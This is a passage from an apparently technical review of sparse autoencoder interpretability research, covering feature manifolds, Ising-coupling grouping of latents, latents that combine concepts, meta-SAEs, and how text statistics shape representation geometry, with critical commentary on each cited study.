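With more latents, the couplings have no such formula. Bhalla and colleagues estimate them by predicting whether each latent fires from the state of all the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings. They then group latents that are strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively, and check whether each group's activations vary mainly in a few dimensions. On the artificial data, this method recovered the groups and the shapes of the manifolds even when the SAE had not captured them.

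As with partial correlation, the model separates direct from indirect links only if the dictionary contains latents that mark the common cause. The guarantee that a zero coupling means conditional independence also requires every pattern of firing to be possible. TopK SAEs don't meet this requirement, because exactly k latents fire on every input.

### Reading the signs

Bhalla and colleagues use the signs of the couplings to tell the three regimes apart. They define a group's signed cohesion as the average sign (+1 or −1) of its couplings. Capture should give a small group with a cohesion near 1, because all its latents fire together. Shattering should give a large group with a cohesion near −1, and dilution should give a large group with mixed signs.

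This test would misclassify the four-latent code for a circle described in the previous section. In that code, "left" and "right" never fire together, and neither do "up" and "down", but the other four pairs do. The cohesion is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or one third, even though the four latents reconstruct the circle perfectly. The cause is again that SAE activations cannot be negative.

Mixed signs do not prove that a group is disorganized either. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the most problematic regime because they see no coherent principle behind it. But the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku cover the count in a clear order, and they would probably also have mixed signs, since neighbours fire together and distant ones do not.

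Negative couplings between rare latents are also hard to estimate, because even unrelated rare latents seldom fire together. Prompts in which the variable is always present make the couplings much easier to estimate, but choosing such prompts requires knowing the variable.

### Which measure finds the groups

Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures of similarity between latents: Ising couplings, the conditional probability of firing, pointwise mutual information (PMI), decoder cosine and the Pearson correlation of activation strengths. They took the three most important latents for each of three known manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and checked whether latents from the same manifold scored higher with each other than with the rest. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed.

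Clustering by cosine similarity can fail to group the latents that capture a manifold, because these latents may be perpendicular to each other, and those that tile distant regions may point in quite different directions. It still found the weekday rings in GPT-2 and Mistral, because a chain of close neighbours linked the latents.

The evidence is thin, however, because nine latents form only 9 pairs within manifolds and 27 between manifolds, and the researchers judged the result from a plot. The way they selected the latents may also have biased the comparison against cosine. In the method they describe for the benchmark, they remove each chosen latent's direction before choosing the next, which favours latents with dissimilar directions. If they chose the nine latents in the same way, a low cosine within each manifold is partly due to the selection. The comparison also gives little reason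 to prefer the Ising model to the conditional probability, which takes much less computation.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE with about 33,000 latents, without specifying which variables to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific text, from slight to large measurement error. These are selected examples, so they show that the method can find meaningful groups but not how often it does. The researchers call grouping latents after training a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one variable, which makes the statistics less clear.

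### Other ways to group finished latents

Correlation works better when the aim is to find broad types of input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links two latents of a driving model if their on/off firing has a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four groups of 27 to 64 latents. The group most active in a scene indicated the planned route, such as a turn, and reflected the car's speed, although the method used neither. But because the method links only latents that fire together, it would not group latents that each cover a different range of speeds.

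*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups latents by mutual information. It keeps the top 1 per cent of pairs and finds 814 groups of at least four latents. Mutual information can in principle detect both joint firing and exclusion, but exclusion between rare latents barely raises it. If two latents each fire on 1 per cent of samples, their normalized mutual information is 1 when they always fire together and 0.002 when they never do.

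*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) groups latents by their tuning curves in a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. It measured each latent's response to moving stripes in eight orientations and at five speeds of flicker, then clustered the responses. This groups latents that respond most strongly to the same stimulus. Latents that tile one variable respond most strongly to different values of it, so the method would tend to separate them.

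Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for simplices. With three possible states, a simplex is a triangle with one corner per state, and a point inside it gives the probability of each state. He divided about 16,000 latents of Gemma 2 9B into groups, so that the decoder directions in each group lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. He then examined 13 of the groups that fitted a simplex.

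To rule out tiling, he tested whether position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the group's best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed in at least one of two settings. None of three random groups passed by the printed figures, although one did according to a table caption. The clearest case seemed to represent grammatical person, and steering within that group also worked better than steering within the random groups.

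This test does not exclude tiling as Bhalla and colleagues define it. Levinson assumes that if the latents were tiles, the best one would already carry all the predictive information. But a "Monday" latent cannot distinguish Tuesday from Friday, so the position on a tiled ring would also predict better than any single latent. A fairer test would compare the position with all the latents in the group together.

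### Learning subspaces from the start

Goodfire also doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that subspaces built from clusters of similar SAE latents outperformed other baselines, but proposes learning subspaces directly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar proposal, arguing that ordinary SAEs must use many decoder directions to represent one multidimensional feature.

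In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single latents with blocks of directions. Each block is either on or off, and the sparsity limit counts the blocks that are on. Within an active block, the coordinates can take any value, including negative ones. One block with two directions can therefore cover a whole circle, so dividing the circle into tiles doesn't reduce the number of active blocks.

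On artificial sums of manifolds, three versions of the method reached an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, let the SAE use its best latents, but only as many as a block has directions. A manifold spread over 20 tiles would score badly even if the tiles together reconstructed it well, so the low score does not mean that the SAE lost half of the information. The data also follow the block method's assumptions exactly.

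The test also included MFA, which assigns each data point to one component instead of adding several, and scored only 0.38. If a model represents seven weekdays and ten temperatures, adding a point for the day to a point for the temperature requires 17 detectors, while representing every combination separately requires 70. When Fel and colleagues changed MFA to add its components, its score rose to about 0.88.

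Fel and colleagues' best evidence from a real network concerns curves in the image model Inception-v1. Individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations, whereas a single block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the full circle. They conclude that the large number of SAE latents for orientation is an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network. The block at least shows that reconstruction does not require separate latents for different ranges of orientation, but it does not show whether later layers use orientation as one variable or use separate ranges of it.

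In DINOv3, another image model, blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. Fel and colleagues take this as an estimate of how many dimensions a visual concept has. But the sparsity limit is on the number of blocks used, so representing two unrelated features that often occur together in one block uses up less of the limit than representing them in two. Some blocks could therefore combine simpler features, which would make the estimate too high.

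### Whether "manifold" is the right word

Bhalla and colleagues say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it applies. In mathematics, the word implies a smooth, continuous surface, and nobody has shown that model representations meet that definition.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposed an alternative. As *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) summarises it, a concept is a region made up of corners and the points between them, and activations are sums of points from such regions. *The Shape of Beliefs* also examines how Llama 3.2 represents the mean and spread of a distribution. A sum of manifolds describes this representation approximately, but the two quantities may interact rather than simply add.

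The best description may depend on the variable. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and Niu (2025) compared several candidate shapes for each time-related feature they studied and found circles, lines and separate clusters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that features are almost certainly not all directions, but that directions approximate some features well.

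The evidence conflicts on whether Llama 3.1 8B represents weekdays as a continuous variable. Bhalla and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average towards the next and report that the model's answer changed smoothly, but experiments by Gupta and colleagues at an earlier layer suggest seven separate states. A smooth response is weak evidence for a continuous variable, because a small change in an activation usually causes only a small change in the output, even between two unrelated clusters. Checking whether ordinary text produces activations in between is more informative, for instance whether the activation for "72.5 degrees" falls between those for "72 degrees" and "73 degrees".

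## Latents that combine other concepts

A single latent can combine several concepts in one direction, as the "Sunday in opening hours" latent does in the invented shop dictionary. This differs from the ring of weekdays, where several latents share one variable. If real dictionaries contain many latents that combine concepts, a latent is not a basic unit of what the model represents, even when its label is clear.

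### Two codes for a red square

Suppose a model represents a red square as the sum of two features of strength 1, whose directions r ("red") and s ("square") are perpendicular. An SAE can reconstruct this sum exactly with either two latents or one. The separate code uses a "red" latent and a "square" latent, each with an activation of 1. The combined code uses one "red square" latent with direction (r + s)/√2 and an activation of √2.

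With ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common and independent of each other, the codes compare as follows:

| | Separate code | Combined code |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 20 | 100 |
| Latents active per object | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation per object | 2 | 1.41 |
| How often each latent fires | 1 object in 10 | 1 object in 100 |

The combined code again has the lower sparsity penalty, but it needs five times as many latents. A dictionary that is too narrow for all 100 can still use the combined code for some objects. Suppose it has the 20 separate latents and one spare, and the loss adds 0.1 for each active latent. Using the spare for "red square" would lower the loss by 0.1 on one object in 100, or by 0.001 on average. Using it for a new property of strength 1, such as "striped", would remove an error of 1 and add a penalty of 0.1 on each striped object, lowering the loss there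 by 0.9. So "red square" is the better use of the spare latent unless more than about one object in 900 is striped. Wide dictionaries already have latents for the common properties, so they should contain more combinations of those properties.

The combined code works less well when strengths vary. If red has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the "red square" latent alone misses a tenth of the vector's squared length.

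### An experiment with known features

With two colours and two shapes, both codes need four latents. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. A small network like that of Elhage and colleagues compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular one. The researchers then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the resulting two-dimensional activations.

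When colour and shape always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned directions between the axes, which represent combinations of colour and shape. Only one of five SAEs with the same settings found any true features. When the strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned clean combinations.

The equal-strength result is weaker than it looks. A commenter on the post pointed out that these inputs lie exactly on the diagonals between the axes, so the combinations are the natural features of the data, and Anders agreed.

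The L1 penalty explains this result better than the data's principal directions, the explanation the same reader gave. Inputs with independent strengths fill a whole square, and a uniformly filled square varies equally in every direction. For an input with strengths a and b, where a is the larger, the total activation is a + b with latents along the axes and √2·a with latents along the diagonals. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these average 1 and 0.94, so the L1 penalty is lower for the diagonals. Both codes reconstruct the input exactly and normally use two active latents, so a penalty on the number of active latents would not favour either one.

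Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75 per cent of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs found the true features, but not reliably. By the same calculation as before, exact reconstruction now requires an average total activation of 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals, so the L1 penalty favours the true features. It does so whenever more than about 22 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. The researchers also blame the penalty for these failures, but the SAEs that still learned combinations probably got stuck during training, unless the penalty was so strong that exact reconstruction no longer minimised the loss.

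Adding a penalty on the cosines between decoder directions did not help. The four combinations have the same angles between them as the four true features, so both sets get the same penalty. A dictionary whose latents are all perpendicular or opposite can therefore still consist of combinations. Anders and colleagues expect the problem to shrink with more colours and shapes, because each combination would be rare.

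### New latents and refinements

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare SAEs of different widths with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* does this with a method called stitching, mainly on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. The researchers insert a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented this information and now adds it twice, so the inserted latent is a refinement of existing ones.

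Testing every set of latents would take too long, so the researchers sort them by decoder cosine. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its cosine with every latent in the narrower SAE is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE are novel compared with the SAE half its width. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its cosines with the closest latents in the narrower SAE are about 0.3. On inputs where it fires, the narrower SAE's error is 22 per cent higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's error is 13 per cent higher.

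Adding all the novel latents reduced the narrower SAE's error by almost 10 per cent, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain so many novel latents, because 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold in another SAE of the same width. The narrower SAE therefore missed some information altogether.

The cosine rule can misjudge combinations, however. A "red square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "square", so it narrowly counts as a refinement. A "large red square" latent with three equal parts has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the narrower SAE had all three parts. Still, the rule works on average for GPT-2, where latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.4.

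The researchers replaced similar latents in the narrower SAE with the refinements. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected if the wider SAE used more combinations. Their effect on the error is unclear, because the main text reports an average improvement while a caption in the appendix describes a general increase. Some refinements were similar to several latents in the narrower SAE. The researchers suspected that these refinements were combinations, because a latent produced by splitting a general one should resemble only that general latent.

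### Breaking decoder directions into parts

To look for the parts directly, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE, in this case the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and represents each direction as a sum of about four of them.

Many of the results make sense. The direction of an "Albert Einstein" latent breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. That of an "Android operating system" latent breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Californian cities are hardly part of the concept of Android, but they fit the kind of text in which Android appears.

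The researchers also tested the decompositions on 1,000 randomly chosen latents. They gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from a list of five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. A harder test would use similar options, such as Einstein and four other physicists.

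Better evidence comes from comparing the meta-latents with the 3,072 latents of an ordinary SAE, trained on GPT-2's activations rather than on the wider dictionary. The two sets of directions were very similar. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. The latents of a narrow dictionary can therefore serve as parts for the latents of a wide one.

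The paper concludes that latents in wide SAEs are often not atomic. This is well supported as a claim about the dictionary, but it doesn't follow that GPT-2 represents Einstein by adding features such as those for scientists and Germany. The model could have a separate Einstein feature that lies close to those features because they all have similar effects on the output. Anthropic gave this explanation for clusters in its one-layer model. A meta-SAE would decompose the direction of a separate Einstein feature in the same way.

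The decompositions are also incomplete, since the meta-SAE explains only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. This corresponds to an angle of roughly 42 degrees between a direction and its reconstruction. It is still far above chance, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5 per cent of another random direction. The unexplained remainder may contain what distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. One could test this by removing the remainder from the model's activations and checking whether the model still recalls facts about Einstein in particular.

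### Whether active latents behave like a bag of parts

If latents represent parts of concepts, a combined concept should activate the latents for its parts. For example, the latents that fire on "shovel" should also fire on "yellow shovel", along with some latents for "yellow". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this expectation.

The first experiments used artificial data made from known, nearly perpendicular features. For each pair of features, they compared the set of latents active when both features were present to the set of all latents active on either feature alone. In the basic test, the overlap typically scored between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the sets are identical. This test was easy because the features occurred independently and no pair was especially common. A high score also does not prove that the SAE found the features, since an SAE whose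 latents all fired on every input would score 1.

For the test on language models, the researchers wrote 200 sequences that started with a noun and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as colours, sizes or conditions. They inserted each phrase into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded which latents fired on the noun. The lost-latent rate is

R = (latents active on the plain noun but not after the adjectives) / (latents active on the plain noun)

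The rate was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It rose with the number of adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The broad pattern held for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Combined latents could cause such losses, because a "yellow shovel" latent would make the "yellow" and "shovel" latents unnecessary. But few dictionaries would have a latent for so rare a combination, let alone for a noun with five adjectives. Feature absorption could also stop some latents from activating, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because the losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption. However, they compared SAE types on different language models, so differences between the models could hide an effect of the SAE type.

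They applied the same SAE to the preceding layers to check whether the lost latents had been active earlier. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent had been, usually on the noun. At the point of loss, about 80 per cent of these previously active latents had a value near zero on the noun before the SAE applied its threshold. Few were strongly negative, so the adjectives did not actively suppress them. However, "near zero" included everything up to the threshold, so the 80 per cent figure does not show how many latents narrowly missed it.

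Some of the lost latents may never have represented the shovel. In "This is a shovel", the noun is the fourth word and comes directly after "a". Adding an adjective changes both, so latents that respond to position or to the preceding word should change too. Using an adjective that adds almost no meaning, as in "This is a certain shovel", would show how much of the loss is unrelated to colour or size.

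Bolik and colleagues also compared sets of active latents with human judgements about categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between the latents for "bird" and those for each species did not predict these typicality rankings, with correlations around zero in most categories. When they used the overlap to sort words into categories, the best result was slightly worse than with the model's own embeddings. The sets followed the similarities in the model's activations more closely than they followed human judgements. Earlier work had found the same mismatch with typicality in the activations themselves, so it is not specific to SAEs.

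### Combinations missing from the training data

A combined code fails when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. Suppose an SAE has latents for red squares, blue squares and blue circles but has never seen a red circle. In terms of directions,

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

The SAE cannot use this formula, because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Its best reconstruction of the red circle activates "red square" and "blue circle" at half strength. This captures half of the red circle's squared length and contains as much blue and square as red and circle. Separate latents for red and circle would reconstruct it exactly.

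*Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses artificial data with known factors to test SAEs on combinations of factors absent from training. In a simple version, factor 1 appears with factor 2 during training, and factor 2 with factor 3, but factors 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. The task is to tell whether factor 1 is above 0.5. A method that tracks factor 2 instead can do well in training but fail in the test.

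The problem is solvable. Given the true directions, an iterative algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations, with from 50 to 10,000 factors. SAEs did no better overall than a linear classifier applied directly to the activations. The researchers then kept an SAE's decoder directions but replaced its encoder with the iterative algorithm. This hardly helped, so the SAE's learned directions were the main problem.

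More training data did not close the gap for SAEs, but with 100 factors it helped a classical method that learns its directions while using the iterative algorithm. With up to 500 factors, that method reached 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for the linear classifier. Like the SAEs, it failed to find the right directions when there were thousands of factors. The SAEs' wrong directions could be combinations that were common in training, but the paper does not establish this. It also notes that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text, so the result has not been confirmed for language models.

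In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the latents of SAEs for image models to 312 labelled attributes of birds. They suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent for "yellow" and differ in their other latents, but they did not measure this.

Small groups of latents did match the attributes better than single latents. In one SAE, half of the attributes needed at most five latents. This is weak evidence for composition, because a group counts as active when any of its latents fires. A "yellow" latent and a "head" latent would together detect "yellow or head", which includes a bird with a yellow belly. The method is better suited to finding fragments of one attribute than parts of a combination.

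Klotz and colleagues then edited photographs to change only one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. In TopK SAEs, latents matched the labels better as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 latents, but the matched latents responded much less reliably to the edits. This could be because latents represent combinations of attributes, and an edit can produce a combination that no latent covers. Overfitting to the bird photographs could also explain it. Reliability did not fall as sharply in JumpReLU SAEs when the researchers used groups of latents, so the result also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

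## Structure that comes from the data and the model

Two latents may have similar directions because the model itself places two related features close together. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, independent features spread as far apart as possible, but features in real text are not independent. Several later works argue that the statistics of text are enough to produce clusters and rings inside a model, before anyone trains an SAE on it.

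### What superposition leaves unexplained

Jake Mendel's 2024 essay for Apollo Research starts with a test of understanding. One researcher describes a model's activation space, and another has to use only that description to build a space that works equally well. The description lists 100 million features with accurate labels and explains that each activation vector is a sum of the active features' directions. The builder can choose any directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

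Mendel argues that this would not be enough, even with a perfect SAE, though it would be if superposition were a complete explanation. The same features would fire on the same text in the copy, but it would lose structure such as the order of the weekdays, and a model could do less with it. Providing the SAE's decoder weights would repair the copy but explain nothing, because nobody understands what a large table of weights contains.

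Mendel offers no theory but describes three forms one could take. The first is just a separate explanation for each circle and cluster. The second is a general account of how features are arranged, which would supplement superposition. The third, which Mendel considers quite likely, is a new theory that replaces superposition. To illustrate the third, Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences always matches their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and other boats. A clustering method would find "blue" and "boat" groups, even though nobody built the space from such groups. SAEs might similarly succeed on a space whose basic units are not directions.

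One of the researchers who found the weekday rings wrote in a comment on the Apollo Research essay that such arrangements did not seem to be everywhere. Among about 2,000 clusters of latents from Mistral 7B, only the clusters for days of the week and months were clearly interesting.

Mendel allows that a more sophisticated description might include the correlations between features. Scherlis objects that this concedes the whole point, because the correlations contain nearly all of the geometry. That depends on what is being correlated. The cosines between directions determine the geometry, apart from a rotation of the whole space. How often features occur together determines it only if some rule turns co-occurrence into angles, and the works below propose such rules.

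### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the toy model's experiment with real text. They split Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block as a list f of zeros and ones, called a bag of words. As in the toy model, a network compresses f into m numbers and rebuilds it as ReLU(WᵀWf + b). The true features are known because they are the words themselves, but they have the correlations of real text.

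The reconstruction of word i has two parts besides the offset:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ), summed over the other words j

Here wᵢ is the direction of word i. The first term is the signal, which depends on whether word i is present. The sum is the interference from other words. If words were independent, this sum would be noise. In that case, the network would need directions with a length of about one to keep the signal strong, and a negative offset so that the ReLU could remove the noise.

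Interference between correlated words can help reconstruct them. Suppose two words always appear together, and the network has one dimension for both. It can represent both with the same vector, of length 1/√2. When the words appear, half of each word's reconstructed value comes from its own signal and half from the other word's interference, so both reconstructions are exactly 1. When neither appears, both are 0.

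Prieto and colleagues show that this holds more generally for a network without the ReLU. Its best solution projects the data onto the first m principal components. If the data vary in at most m directions, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference on each feature is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ once the averages are subtracted.

Real text varies in far more directions than that, so the network combines both methods. It reconstructs almost nothing from the word "Beatles" alone, but does much better on ordinary text because the band members' surnames and other related words add to the reconstruction. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the samples that contained "Beatles". When the related words appear without "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU prevent a false detection.

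### Why compression and weight decay favour it

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about one for each feature it represents, so its squared weights add up to about d for d features. The squared weights of a projection onto m dimensions add up to exactly m. In the two-word example, the totals are 2 and 1. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals would be 10,000 and 200, if the filtering network could represent all the words. Weight decay therefore favours directions that follow the correlations, most strongly when m is much smaller than d.

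Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features that co-occur in a cycle, like months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a ring. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions. Six dimensions are enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis, so the ReLU can remove the interference within each pair. With 12 dimensions, all the features were perpendicular to each other.

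Results on Wikipedia text were similar. With 200 dimensions, a UMAP plot of the word directions showed clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The researchers judged the clusters from coloured plots and did not measure clustering, although two other layout methods also showed the clusters.

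The months formed a ring in calendar order. Applying PCA directly to the data, without any network, also produces a ring, because January shares more text with February and December than with August. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. As the network grew wider, the months became perpendicular sooner than the Roman numerals, probably because months are more common and so get their own dimensions earlier.

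A network can place a word in a sensible position without representing it well. Even words whose reconstruction explained less than 30 per cent of their variance formed meaningful clusters, since the network had placed them according to the words they usually appear with. If language models do the same with rare concepts, a rare feature's neighbours could look convincing even though the model barely represents the feature itself.

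### Presence and value

Some rings and maps cannot come from correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to name the compass direction between two American cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two inputs occurred together more often than any other two. The networks still represented the numbers as circles and the cities as a map of the United States.

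To explain this, the researchers distinguish two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". These features need no particular arrangement, and get one only if their correlations and the shortage of dimensions favour it. A value-coding feature records a number along a direction, such as a city's longitude. Two of these, such as longitude and latitude, form a map because they are coordinates, whether or not the network is short of dimensions.

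The two networks relied on these coordinates. Keeping only the directions that encode them reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent for the cities and from 100 to 94 per cent for addition. Removing only those directions reduced it to 22 and 3 per cent, respectively.

They suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether an arrangement matches the features' co-activation. This check is informative mainly when there is a mismatch, because both explanations can predict the same shape. For example, weekdays occur together in a cyclic pattern, and a model that calculates with dates would also benefit from arranging them in a ring.

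### Rings from the symmetry of language

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shapes mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They work with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a vector based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Earlier work showed that the inner product of two such vectors approximates the words' pointwise mutual information (PMI).

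The main assumption is a symmetry: the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. March and May are then as closely related as August and October. For evenly spaced points on a cycle, a table of PMIs with this symmetry always has waves as its eigenvectors. A month at position x, which runs from −1 to 1 over the year, therefore gets the coordinates

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

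The first two coordinates trace a circle. The others add faster waves, which appear as ripples in a three-dimensional plot. The sizes aₙ depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially. With an exponential fall, aₙ shrinks as n grows, and for twelve months the circle accounts for at most about 63 per cent of the variation, so a flat plot of the ring leaves out more than a third.

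The theory predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years instead of a ring, because years do not wrap around. It also explains why a linear probe can read the year from a curved representation, since a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. The predicted shapes closely matched those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and the internal representations of larger language models looked similar.

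The ring doesn't depend on months occurring together. The researchers deleted every month-to-month entry from the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings. The months still formed a ring in the right order, because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. The more seasonal words there are, the more of the table the season accounts for, and the less a few deleted entries matter. A handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

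This matters for anyone who searches a dictionary by co-activation. Latents for different months could form a ring even if they never fired in the same document, because they are all related to the same seasonal words. Methods that remove indirect links, such as partial correlation, might remove the relation that produced the ring.

The two theories make different predictions for models with plenty of dimensions. The ring disappears in the bag-of-words network, because perpendicular directions reconstruct the input perfectly, but it remains in a word embedding model, because the vectors have to reproduce how words co-occur. A language model also has to predict words from other words, so keeping related words close can help even when there is room to separate them. I therefore don't expect rings to vanish from larger language models just because they vanish from wide bag-of-words networks.

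### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that cosine similarity between representations may encode a feature's intrinsic geometry through the shortest paths that stay on the manifold. This would connect distances between representations to distances between concepts. They checked the theory's assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and on activations of large language models.

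The exponential case from Karkada and colleagues shows why it helps to measure distance along the curve. Suppose the cosine between two years falls by a factor of e for every 20 years between them. Years 20 apart then have a cosine of 0.37, years 100 apart 0.007, and years 200 apart 0.00005. The last two pairs both look unrelated, although one gap is twice the other. Adding up many short steps along the curve would recover the difference, but a dictionary has only a few points on each curve, so the steps between them may be too long for this to work well. If cosines fall off this way, a high cosine between two latents on the same manifold helps show how close their values are, but a cosine near zero gives little information about how far apart they are.

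### Agreement between training runs

If data determine geometry, networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights should arrive at similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compress evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions and then pick the class with the most evidence. They used three kinds of data:

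- Uncorrelated inputs were active independently of each other.
- Paired inputs were always active together with a partner from another class.
- Globally correlated inputs followed a cycle, so that neighbouring classes were often active together.

For each kind, they trained ten networks, computed the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network, and correlated these cosines between every pair of networks. The table shows the average correlations.

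| Network | Uncorrelated | Paired | Globally correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Independent features can therefore end up in almost any arrangement. Correlations within separate pairs leave most of the angles free to vary, while a cycle that links all the features nearly fixes their arrangement.

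The paired features also became perpendicular, whereas correlated words in the bag-of-words network had features that pointed partly in the same direction. This is probably because the tasks differ. A network that picks the stronger of two classes that are active together has to keep them apart, while one that reconstructs which words are present can use one word as evidence for another. The same kind of correlation can therefore make features more similar or make them perpendicular, so the data alone do not determine the geometry.

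Stevinson and colleagues found high agreement in image classifiers too, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between runs on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to be close together. But when the researchers started from a model already trained on millions of images, accuracy was almost perfect, the classes were nearly evenly spaced, and their order varied from run to run. They conclude that the shared order reflected which classes the weaker networks confused.

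### From the model to the dictionary

These results concern small networks, word vectors or a model's activations, so they don't on their own explain an SAE's decoder directions. If each latent matched one feature exactly, the decoder directions would have the same angles between them as the features. But SAEs can also produce angles that the features don't have. In the artificial hierarchy, the true directions were perpendicular, yet the learned child directions leaned towards their parents.

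Prieto and colleagues propose using the bag-of-words network to evaluate SAEs. It would be a good place to measure how much of an SAE's geometry comes from the network. One could train an SAE on the compressed vectors, match its latents to words, and compare the cosines between latents with those between the words' true directions. Repeating this at widths where the months form a ring and at widths where they are perpendicular would show whether the SAE's geometry changes with the network's.

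An SAE may faithfully inherit geometry that plays no part in the model's computation. Mendel points out in an Apollo Research essay that a dataset contains far more structure than a model uses, and that an interpretability method may pick out structure that the model doesn't use. Word embeddings, for example, contain a ring of months but perform no calculation with it. The same may be true of GPT-2's rings, given how badly it answers questions about dates. Finding out whether a model uses an arrangement, and for what, requires interventions on the activations, like those on the weekday rings in Mistral and Llama.

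## Structure that comes from the training of the dictionary

The relations between latents can change even when the model stays the same. An SAE's width, sparsity and rule for choosing active latents all affect the dictionary, and each can make two latents look more or less related than the model's own features are.

### One pair before and after absorption

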